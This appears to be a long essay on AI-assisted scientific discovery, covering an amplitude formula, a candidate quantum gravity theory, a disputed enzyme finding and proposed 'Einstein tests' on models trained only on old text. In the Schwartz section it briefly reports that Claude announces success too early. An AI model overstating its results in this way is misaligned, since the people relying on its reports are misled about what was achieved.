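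*The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) describes a special "half-collinear" arrangement in which this argument fails and the amplitude need not vanish. Some of the formula's denominators are also zero in this arrangement, so a zero numerator no longer guarantees a zero amplitude. The physicists had calculated the first few cases by hand, but the expressions quickly became unmanageable. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An unreleased OpenAI model then proved the formula after running for 12 hours, and the physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing it up.

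Lupsasca called this "the first significant discovery in theoretical physics that is done by an AI". He works for OpenAI, and Strominger had become a visiting scientist there by October. Strominger was more guarded, saying that the group might have found a clever trick the next day or might never have found one.

The formula is new and very probably correct, but it belongs with the mathematical results. It follows from a theory that physicists have accepted for fifty years, so they can check it by calculation alone. An experiment could not test it, because *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) places the half-collinear arrangement in a spacetime with two time dimensions, or among particles whose momenta are complex numbers. In March, OpenAI reported a similar result for gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, in *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons*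 (2026).

### Thirty-six manuscripts

*Is ‘vibe physics’ the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that in the same month the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz told a conference that physicists who used AI could produce "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one Einstein". It also reports that the next speaker, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, replied that asking questions was the essence of physics and still entirely a human job.

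Schwartz's later account of his work with Claude, written for Anthropic's website and summarised by NDTV Profit, comes close to Ginsberg's view. In December 2025 he had compared Claude to a good graduate student working 20 times as fast, but it followed dead ends until he redirected it, and he had to fix its prose. The following summer he started looking for problems that suited the model, which meant problems that needed wide reading, programming and long calculations. With Claude he built a toolkit for exact calculation that solved 30 difficult integrals from particle physics, 15 of which nobody had calculated before. Integrals suit this approach because a computer can check each exact answer against a numerical estimate.

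The same equations appear in many sciences, so Schwartz applied the toolkit to other fields. Within three months he had 36 manuscripts in 18 fields. Their subjects include the lives of forest trees, 5.7 billion pairs of human mutations and word stress in 6,072 languages. He says he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but admits that he tends to just agree with them in others.

Specialists therefore had to do much of the judging, and they often found the results technically correct but unremarkable. An ecologist warned that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", and then helped turn it into a better model. Schwartz also complains that Claude announces success too early and cannot be trusted to identify what is interesting. His 36 manuscripts are good evidence that an expert with an agent can produce papers very quickly, but they are little evidence of discovery until other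 scientists use the results.

### An enzyme system and four years of prior work

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual genetic system in phages. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene lies beside a repeating pattern of DNA, rather like the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Dario Amodei wrote that he suspected "a new gene editing mechanism".

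Anthropic's biologists asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases in a huge database. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes, which were then cut to the 20 most compelling, and one agent noticed the pattern. Anthropic said that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Together the agents worked almost 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, so the speed came largely from running many agents at once.

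This prompt was more open-ended than the questions in the other cases. The biologists chose the enzyme family, but the agents had to recognise what was worth investigating further, a judgement Schwartz would not trust Claude to make.

Anthropic's scientists ran laboratory experiments but have not established what the system does, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but preliminary, and said they do not demonstrate gene editing. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only to have discovered the pattern beside it.

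Even that may not have been first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied these enzymes for four years and had found the associated RNA molecules and protein more than a year earlier. The group had not published, but its members had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on that material. In a statement quoted in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

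Nobody has produced evidence of a leak, and two groups searching the same public databases could easily find the same thing. If Anthropic is right, its agents took less than a day to reach a finding that a specialist group had made during a long project. But the specialists found it first, so the case does not show AI surpassing them. Nobody yet knows how important the finding is.

### A theory of quantum gravity

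In September 2025 Sam Altman asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future model that solved quantum gravity, and could explain how, would count as artificial general intelligence. Deutsch said it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Fourteen months later a physicist at Stanford University and OpenAI published a candidate theory he had worked out with GPT-6 Astra.

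General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, while quantum mechanics describes matter and the other forces. Physicists have no tested theory that combines them. The obvious approach, applying quantum rules to small ripples in a fixed spacetime, gives infinite answers at high energies.

Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, does not assume a fixed background spacetime. He considers the region between two events, meaning every point that could be visited on the way from the first to the second without exceeding the speed of light. Light rays form the region's boundary. He solves the equations that constrain the gravitational field on that boundary, then applies quantum rules only to the parts of the field that those equations leave undetermined.

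As a check, he calculates the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons. The answer is finite, although the usual method, which expands in powers of the gravitational constant G, gives infinity. A simple integral (not from the preprint) behaves in the same way:

∫₁^∞ dk / (k(1 + Gk)) = ln(1 + 1/G).

This is finite for any G above zero. But if one expands in powers of G first, the first term is the integral of 1/k, which grows without limit. An infinite answer can therefore come from the approximation method.

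Chandrasekaran also derives three known results: the formula for a black hole's entropy (a quarter of the horizon's area in suitable units), a correction to it that Ashoke Sen had calculated by other means, and Einstein's equations as an approximation. A theory of quantum gravity would have to reproduce all three, but they were available to him and the model in advance, as the drift in Mercury's orbit was to Einstein. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that the theory covers only empty space, that a footnote describes one step as heuristic, and that nothing in the preprint can currently be measured.

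The day after the preprint appeared, Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He regards Chandrasekaran as a serious physicist and thinks the classical part of the work looks sound, but says the work "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory.

- **Order of steps.** Solving the restrictions first and applying quantum rules afterwards may give a different theory from doing it the other way round, and the preprint does not compare them.
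- **Symmetry.** In general relativity, the choice of coordinates makes no physical difference. Oppenheim says that the preprint assumes this for the quantum theory without showing that any such theory exists.
- **Entropy.** The derivation does not count a black hole's microscopic states. It depends on the claim that a region has finitely many independent states, and he says that the proof of this assumes its conclusion.
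- **Classical limit.** The recovery of Einstein's equations uses an operator for the energy that the preprint never constructs.

Chandrasekaran claims in an appendix that his version of gravity satisfies the axioms, so the disagreement about symmetry is over whether that argument works, which specialists will need time to decide. Oppenheim has a rival theory, and he did not check everything himself. He had a group of Claude agents list 21 known obstacles to this kind of approach. In their assessment, the preprint solved one, avoided seven, assumed away six and did not mention the other seven. In atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a physicist also worked through the preprint with Claude, because "nobody has the actual time to read papers anymore", and ended up with serious doubts. Using a model is a reasonable way to look for weak points in a theory, but its assessment needs as much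 checking as the theory itself.

Woit was harsher, calling the preprint "worthless slop". He saw no reason to spend time on it because he had seen thousands of similar claims about quantum gravity fail. That is a fair reason for low expectations, but it does not identify a mistake. He also contrasted physics with mathematics, where readers can tell from a Lean proof of something important that an unreadable manuscript contains something of value, whereas a long paper in theoretical physics carries no such guarantee. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more impressed by the labour involved. In Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat*, he estimates that the calculations would once have taken years and now took a few months and 400 million tokens.

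Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports Chandrasekaran's view that the scientist's job is to choose the question, set the physical assumptions and judge which answers matter, while agents calculate, explore alternatives and review arguments. He does not claim that the model found the theory by itself. If the theory turned out to be right, it would be a major discovery made by a person with exceptionally fast help from AI.

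### Who asked, and who tested

People set the direction of the research in every case. The claims about nature that were tested in a laboratory had only early tests, usually run by the team that made the claim.

| Case | Who chose the question | What was new | What people tested | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | Google's team | New uses for known compounds | Effect on cells in a dish | The team and its partners |
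| Co-Scientist, phage DNA | Penadés's group | One step beyond its 2023 paper | Use of tails from different phages | Penadés's group and colleagues |
| Robin | FutureHouse | A known class of drug for another eye disease | Effect on retinal cells in a dish | FutureHouse |
| Kosmos | Scientists who used it | Four of seven highlighted findings | Accuracy of statements in its reports | Independent scientists |
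| GPT-5, immune cells | Unutmaz | A proposed mechanism | The mechanism, in cells | Unutmaz's laboratory |
| Gluon formula | Strominger | A general formula | The derivation, by hand | The paper's authors |
| Schwartz's manuscripts | Schwartz, with specialists | 15 integrals and many minor results | Plots and conclusions, unevenly | Schwartz and some specialists |
| Enzyme system | Anthropic's biologists, in broad terms | A DNA pattern, though Mestre claims priority | First experiments; function unknown | Anthropic |
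| Quantum gravity | Chandrasekaran | A proposed theory | Nothing by experiment | Nobody; critics have examined the argument |

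## Tests on models that know only the past

Physicists may need decades to find out whether a new theory of quantum gravity is right, but they already know that relativity passed its tests. Several researchers have therefore proposed giving an AI system only what scientists knew before a great discovery and checking whether it makes the discovery by itself. The usual choice is relativity, which comprises special relativity (1905), which deals with space, time and motion, and general relativity (1915), which deals with gravity. The difficulty of the test depends on which of Einstein's steps the system has to take.

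### What Einstein started from

In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light and sent the halves along perpendicular paths. If the Earth moved through the ether, the two travel times should have differed slightly, but Michelson and Morley found no such effect. Many physicists still believed in the ether, as Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, and Lorentz explained the result by proposing that moving bodies contract. At the Earth's orbital speed, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, the contraction would shorten the planet by only about 6 centimetres.

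In modern notation, Lorentz's equations for an observer moving at speed v are

x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. Lorentz regarded t as the true time and t′ as an aid to calculation. Einstein treated both as what real clocks would show, and neither as more correct.

Einstein came to special relativity from other puzzles. As a teenager he had imagined chasing a beam of light. According to *Einstein World Models* (2026), he later wrote that he ought to see a motionless wave, which seemed impossible from both experience and Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism. His 1905 paper opens by pointing out that a magnet moving towards a coil of wire produces the same current as a coil moving towards a magnet, yet physicists explained the two cases differently.

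In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall would not feel his own weight. Gravity seems to disappear inside a small falling box, and a person in a box accelerating through empty space would feel a pull like gravity. A beam of light crossing the accelerating box would look curved, so gravity should bend light too. The estimate he published in 1911 of how much the Sun bends starlight was half the correct value.

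From 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him with the geometry of curved spaces. In 1913 they published a theory of gravity with the wrong equations. It gave Mercury's orbit an extra drift of 18 arcseconds per century, while astronomers observed 43. Einstein defended the theory for two years before he gave it up. In November 1915 he presented the correct equations,

G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν.

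The left side describes the curvature of spacetime and the right side the matter and energy in it, with G as Newton's gravitational constant. For a planet, they turn the orbit's long axis on each circuit by

6πGM / (ac²(1 − e²)),

where M is the Sun's mass, a is half the length of the long axis and e measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury this is 0.1035 arcseconds. The planet completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

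### The Einstein test

In May 2026, David Benrimoh of McGill University, David Harel of the Weizmann Institute and three colleagues published a procedure they call the Einstein test. The developers of an AI system first hand over its design and training method. A committee of experts then picks a past breakthrough, without telling the developers in advance, and assembles everything known before it and nothing later. The developers may train the system on this collection, and the system may consult it during the test.

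The examiners next describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, taking care not to point to the facts that later proved crucial. When the system requests an experiment, a team of specialists supplies the result if the experiment was possible in the period. Otherwise, the system must propose another.

The test ends when the system announces a solution or gives up. The system passes if its solution is equivalent in form to the historical one, or better. Benrimoh, Harel and their colleagues do not specify limits on time and computing, or how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. A system that passes would then take a second test, in which it receives all present knowledge and has to discover something new.

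The test also ends if the system gives a wrong answer and asserts that it is right. Einstein would have failed under this rule, because he did the same in 1913. A fairer rule would let the system withdraw an answer and keep working, perhaps with a limit on the number of answers.

Under this pass mark, judges who looked only for equivalent formulas might credit Lorentz with special relativity, because his equations for x′ and t′ are the same as Einstein's. To recognise Einstein's contribution, they would have to judge the system's account of clocks and the ether.

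General relativity is easier to grade, because correct equations give 43 arcseconds for Mercury and wrong ones usually do not. The judges would still have to decide how much of the theory a system must accept. Einstein found in 1917 that his equations did not allow a static universe containing matter, so he added a term that did. Edwin Hubble's observations of 1929 showed that the universe expands, as the original equations had implied (retold in *Continually self-improving AI*, 2026). A system that found the equations but rejected the expansion would have done no worse than Einstein did in 1917.

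Demis Hassabis had proposed a simpler version at a summit in India in February 2026. Developers would train a system only on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI", he said, as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Hassabis defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he expects it sometime after 2030.

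Elon Musk objected that passing the test takes more than general intelligence. He has a point, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. But Hassabis's definition refers to what humans as a species can do, and one human did find the theory. Under that definition, passing would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failing would show little, because a system could equal nearly every scientist and still fail.

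His choice of 1911 also makes the test easier than it sounds. By then Einstein had published his idea about free fall, the link between gravity and acceleration, and his first estimate of how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. A system given those papers would already have the question that led to general relativity and would have to finish the work, though that took Einstein another four years.

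| Text ends | Proposal or model | Already in print | Left to discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1905 | GPT-1905 | Lorentz's equations | Both theories |
| 1911 | Hassabis's test | Special relativity; free fall and the bending of light | Curved spacetime and the field equations |
| About 1913 | History LLMs | The same, and perhaps the failed theory of 1913 | The correct field equations |
| End of 1930 | Talkie | Both theories | Nothing in relativity |

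No agent sold in 2025 can take either version of the test, because its model was trained on text that explains relativity. Developers have to train a new model from scratch, using only text written before the discovery being tested.

### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla built such a model, GPT-1900, for a project called Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on 22 billion tokens of text. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and conversations, and finally used reinforcement learning on observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal), the spectrum of light from hot objects, and radioactive decay. The model has to work out why that physics cannot explain them.

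*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, which describes one early version of the model, reports a score of 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation. This was the highest score during that stretch of training, so it may partly reflect chance. The three observations also belong mostly to the history of quantum physics, so the score shows little about relativity.

The dates of the training text matter even more. The standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, and Hla made a separate version without it. The model he describes as the foundation for his physics-reasoning versions was trained on physics texts up to 1905, according to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. By then Max Planck had published a formula for the light from hot objects that assumed energy comes in fixed amounts, and Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had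 explained radioactivity as one element turning into another. If the collection included those papers or accounts of them, the model could have learned the answers to two of the three puzzles from it. Einstein did not explain the third, the photoelectric effect, until 1905.

Hla has also released a model of the same size, trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. According to *GPT-1905*, its training text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. This makes the model a better starting point for a test on special relativity, since Einstein also knew Planck's and Lorentz's work.

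Talkie, a larger model of this kind, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, repeat Hassabis's question about general relativity, but they could not test this model on it because the training text includes fifteen years of writing about the theory. They suggest later inventions instead, such as the helicopter, the photocopier and Alan Turing's 1936 description of a computing machine.

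So far the researchers have reported simpler tests. They measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also showed the model a few programs in Python, a language invented six decades after its training text ends, and asked it to write new ones. Given 100 chances at each problem, it solved a few. All its correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. Its best answer was a decoder for a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, which it wrote by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows that the model can generalise from a few examples, but it is far from inventing a theory.

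The team also trained a second model of the same design on modern web pages, using the same amount of computing. Talkie did worse than this model on standard tests, but about half of the gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930. They suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects explain the rest.

*History LLMs* describes a family of models whose training text ends close to Hassabis's date. The models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens of newspapers, books, letters and government documents. These sources are useful for studying how people of the time thought, but they probably contain little of the mathematics that general relativity requires.

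None of these projects has reported that a model derived special or general relativity. Their developers have shown that they can train a model on old text and keep most modern knowledge out of it.

### How the answer gets in

The Einstein test requires excluding all later text that bears on the answer, since one sentence in a later footnote could give it away. Levine and colleagues found that an earlier, smaller version of their model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The larger one had learned that the victors of the Second World War had divided Germany. Such facts get in through misdated documents or modern introductions to old books. The team filters documents by looking for words and phrases that are too modern. Such filtering would be difficult for special relativity, because Henri Poincaré was already writing about a "principle of relativity" in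 1904.

Scanning old pages can also introduce errors. A model trained on old text scanned with conventional software learned only 30 percent as well as one trained on text that people had typed out. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70 percent. Modern AI systems read old pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts. Formulas are harder to scan than prose, so a physics test would be affected most.

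Training a model to hold conversations can also introduce modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade Talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. They admit that this shapes the model in ways that do not fit its period. This would be a serious fault in a test on relativity, because a grader trained on modern physics may give slightly higher marks to answers that point towards the theory. Over thousands of rounds, the model would learn to favour such answers without being trained on any text about Einstein.

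Cleaning the training text too thoroughly can also spoil the test. Talkie's text is mostly English, but Einstein wrote his papers in German, and the most complete account of the mathematics he needed was a 1900 article in French by two Italians. A model limited to English would start with less than Einstein had.

The prompt can also give away part of the answer. If the examiners mention only the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, they have already picked the anomaly that matters. Einstein knew that number, but in 1911 the Moon also strayed from its predicted path, and the cause turned out to be irregularities in the Earth's rotation, which required no new theory of gravity. Listing every unexplained observation of the period would be fairer and would make the problem much harder.

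Wrong measurements cause a similar difficulty. Around 1903 Walter Kaufmann's experiments on fast electrons seemed to support a rival of Lorentz's theory, and in 1906 he announced that newer results contradicted both Lorentz and Einstein. Physicists later decided that his measurements were not good enough to settle the matter. If examiners leave out his early results, they give the system help that Einstein did not have, but if they include them, a system that relies on the data may reject the right theory.

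Einstein's own account of his work makes this kind of hindsight worse. His 1905 paper has no references and hardly mentions the previous ten years of research on electrons and the ether. According to *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902* (2026), he kept to this pattern in a 1940 address, where he praised Lorentz's work on the electron but left out Lorentz's equations for moving observers and did not mention Poincaré. Examiners who follow this account will give the system two or three clean principles and ask what follows from them. The system then has only a few pages of algebra to do, because the prompt already supplies the principles, and choosing those from a confused literature was the harder part.

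### Old discoveries in disguise

A cheaper method is to hide from an existing model which discovery the question is about. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment with an open model of 20 billion parameters. The model received two competing explanations and had to identify which one reinterpreted the facts in a new way, as Einstein did with Lorentz's equations. It received each of five cases 12 times with the real names, 12 times with every name replaced, and 12 times with the names replaced and the statistics removed.

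| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Statistics also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. The model did well when it could recognise the episode and no better than chance when it could not. With the names replaced, it still recognised relativity from the formula for γ, even though the letters had changed. Without relativity, the score with replaced names falls to 35 percent (17 of 48 answers).

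The experiment is small and uses a modest model, but it shows a weakness in any disguised test on Einstein's work. The equations are so famous that changing the names does not hide them. The 87 percent came almost entirely from memory, which shows how much testing a model on a known discovery can overstate its ability.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a test that avoids famous equations by using invented laws of nature. The test plan was filed before the experiments began, two judges assessed each answer, and people audited their verdicts. A model cannot have memorized the laws of an invented world, but the world's designer decides in advance which concepts will describe it.

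### Orbits without Newton's law

Another way to keep later knowledge out is to train a model on numbers alone. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with planets. Johannes Kepler's ellipses allowed good predictions of where a planet would be, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the Sun and the planet and r is the distance between them. Newton's law also covers falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also arrive at something like Newton's law.

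Researchers trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens of positions. It predicted the orbits of planets in new systems almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. They repeated this for five samples of solar systems and got a different nonsensical formula each time. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The search itself worked, because the same program found Newton's law every time when it was applied to the predictions of a simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

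Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt did not identify the values as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although the training data of all three models certainly included Newton's law of gravitation.

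This failure is less damning than it looks, because the law is hard to spot in the numbers. In the published example, the planet's distance from the Sun shrinks from 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's, so the force rises by only about 11 percent. To find the law, one has to guess that the values are forces, multiply each by the square of the distance and notice that the result stays the same. An agent that could run code could do this in a few lines. Still, the models failed to connect the numbers with a law they knew, and scientists have to make such connections when they meet an unexplained pattern.

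Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit model's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the model therefore had no information about which bins were next to each other, and it never learned exactly where they lay. Without accurate positions, it could not work out the distances it needed to find the force.

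Liu and colleagues gave a similar model the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small errors during training so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes. Its predictions improved, but it still did not learn Newton's law. When the model had the last 100 positions as input, its internal numbers encoded the ellipse's shape almost perfectly, as Kepler would have described it. When it had only the last two, they encoded the force instead.

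The same kind of model can therefore represent Newton's force, so the failure is not a general limit on such systems. But the researchers chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more, which gave the model a strong hint. The model also did not write down any law, and the researchers had to know about forces to look for them inside it. The version that worked like Kepler made more accurate predictions, so a developer who judged the models only by their errors would have discarded the one that worked like Newton.

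In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) describe a wider trend in which the best-known AI systems in physics, such as those that forecast the weather, predict very well without giving any law, just as ancient astronomers predicted eclipses without knowing about gravity. Their table of discoveries has only a question mark in the space for a new mathematical framework made by AI. A discovery like general relativity would belong there. Zahavy (2026) uses general relativity as his main example in *LLMs can't jump* because it came from very few observations.

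### Why a small model's failure says little

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-1900, this gives 6 × 3.29 billion × 22 billion, or about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, and for Talkie about 2 × 10²². GPT-3, the 2020 model that Altman compared to a high school student, had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Training GPT-3 took about 15 times as much computing as training Talkie and about 700 times as much as training GPT-1900.

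Nobody would expect GPT-3 to derive general relativity. Suppose a model of Talkie's size would fail 99 times in 100 even if very large models can form new theories, and every time if no language model can. A failure is almost equally likely in both cases, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely would lower their estimate of the chance that very large models can form new theories from 50 percent to 49.7 percent (0.99/1.99).

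Small models also lack the large-scale reinforcement learning that made the agents of 2025 good at long problems. Developers could train them on questions with checkable answers from old textbooks, or on generated mathematics exercises that a nineteenth-century student would have understood, but this would be a large project. The agents also do more work on a single problem. OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, half as much text as Talkie was trained on.

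A better experiment would first give the model exam questions that physics students of 1900 could answer. If it failed those, its failure on relativity would not be evidence about its ability to form new theories. If it solved them easily but made no progress on relativity, even with a great deal of computing, that failure would be more informative.

It may be hard to build a model strong enough for that. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Their estimate covers text up to 1930, so there would be less for a test that uses only text up to 1911, and less still for one that uses only text from before 1905. Developers could have the model write its own practice material, as they do with modern models, but they would have to make sure that no modern system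 was involved.

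## Arguments about whether language models can form new theories

Because there is no strong model trained only on old text, the debate over the fourth reading, new theory, rests largely on arguments about how developers train models and how scientists made past discoveries. Some critics argue only that current systems do not form new theories. Others argue that no language model could, however large. One clear example would refute this stronger claim, but repeated failures would not prove it.

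### Good students and yes-men

Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model*, starts from his own career. At school he could predict the exam questions, but as a doctoral student he found that he was a mediocre researcher. He could invent little beyond useless variations on known theories, and he struggled to question what he had learned. His argument has three premises:

1. The advances that matter most come from questions that contradict accepted knowledge, such as whether the Earth might orbit the Sun.
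2. Developers train models to be helpful and compliant, and test them on questions with known answers.
3. Getting better at such questions does not teach anyone to ask new ones.

He concludes that, on current trends, Amodei's "country of geniuses" will be "a country of yes-men on servers".

The third premise has the weakest support. Wolf lists geniuses who struggled as students, including Einstein, who failed the entrance exam of the Zurich polytechnic. But Einstein took the exam at 16, about two years younger than most candidates, and did very well in mathematics and physics. His example shows that someone can be both an excellent student and a genius. High exam scores are poor evidence of genius, because most excellent students are not geniuses, but this does not mean that training on exams prevents genius.

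Wolf's example of CRISPR is also weak support for his first premise. He writes that biologists had regarded it as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and that 25 years passed before anyone thought of using it to edit genes. But biologists found the repeating DNA in 1987 and did not demonstrate its immune function until 2007, and the gene-editing proposal followed in 2012. Most of the delay occurred because they lacked the necessary facts, not because they failed to ask whether CRISPR could edit genes.

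In June 2025 Wolf gave a more technical reason, quoted in *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'* (Nolan, 2025). He said, "Models are just trying to predict the most likely thing", and argued that great discoveries are rarely the most likely thing. But a model's probabilities depend on the text it has received, so an unusual answer can become the most likely continuation if the prompt rules out the usual one.

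*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) tested whether models make that switch. Its simplest puzzle has two known sets with one element each and a hidden set between them. Without further conditions, the natural guess is that the hidden set also has one element. The puzzle then requires an operation that moves something in the hidden set, undoes itself when repeated, and leaves in place the element linked to the first known set. One element is too few because it would have to stay in place, and two are too few because swapping them would move both. If the hidden set can have at most three elements, the only solution is three, with one staying in place and the other two changing places.

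Three of the 14 models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 trials without the extra conditions, and the correct unusual answer in 159 of 162 trials with them. Across all the puzzles, the 14 models gave the natural answer only once in 13,300 trials that ruled it out. This shows that models can abandon a default answer when the prompt contains the reason to do so. Shi and colleagues say that they have not tested whether models can find the reason themselves, as Einstein had to.

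Wolf said he would be impressed if AI linked unrelated fields of mathematics in a way that opened a new area of research, or if it asked the right questions about a discovery too recent for its training data. He expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but said that this would still be a good student's answer and would not change his mind.

He also wrote that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That may have been true in March 2025, but it no longer is, because OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture applied number theory to a problem in geometry. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt had earlier reported that GPT-5 solved an open problem with techniques from an unexpected part of algebraic geometry, though peer review was still pending, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math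 problem without human help*.

The unit-distance result also contradicted what Erdős believed, which a yes-man would not do. Still, a conjecture prompts people to look for a counterexample, whereas nobody had asked Einstein to question whether distant events that are simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for all. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might yet meet Wolf's standard for mathematics if its methods open a new field, though Alpöge chose the analogy behind it. The results up to the autumn of 2026 therefore undermined one of Wolf's supporting claims but not his conclusion.

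### Induction, deduction and the jump

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, bases his argument on three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished in the nineteenth century and illustrated with a bag of beans.

| Inference | What one knows | What one infers |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are from this bag. | These beans are white. |
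| Induction | These beans are from this bag. These beans are white. | All the beans in this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans are from this bag. |

Abduction means guessing at an explanation, which, unlike a deduction, may be false even if the premises are true. Zahavy also uses the term for inventing a new rule, such as an axiom of physics. Einstein called this step from experience to axioms a "jump". According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, but denies that they can invent an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

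The argument for general relativity has four premises:

1. Nobody can deduce the axioms of a theory, because deduction starts from them.
2. Einstein could not have reached them by induction, because Newton's theory fitted the data so well that there was no error to learn from.
3. He reached them by imagining bodily experience, such as standing in an accelerating lift and feeling a pull like gravity.
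4. Language models handle the words of physics without any bodily experience to give them meaning.

Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump, but he thinks a model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions.

The first premise is true of any one set of axioms, but a different starting point can lead to the same theory. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes a reply to Zahavy that cites Richard Feynman's later route to general relativity. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, treated gravity as the effect of a massless spin-2 particle, and derived Einstein's equations without imagining a lift. His derivation shows that the theory can be reached without bodily imagination, but it does not show that anyone could have taken this route first, because he already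 knew the answer and used physics that did not exist in 1907.

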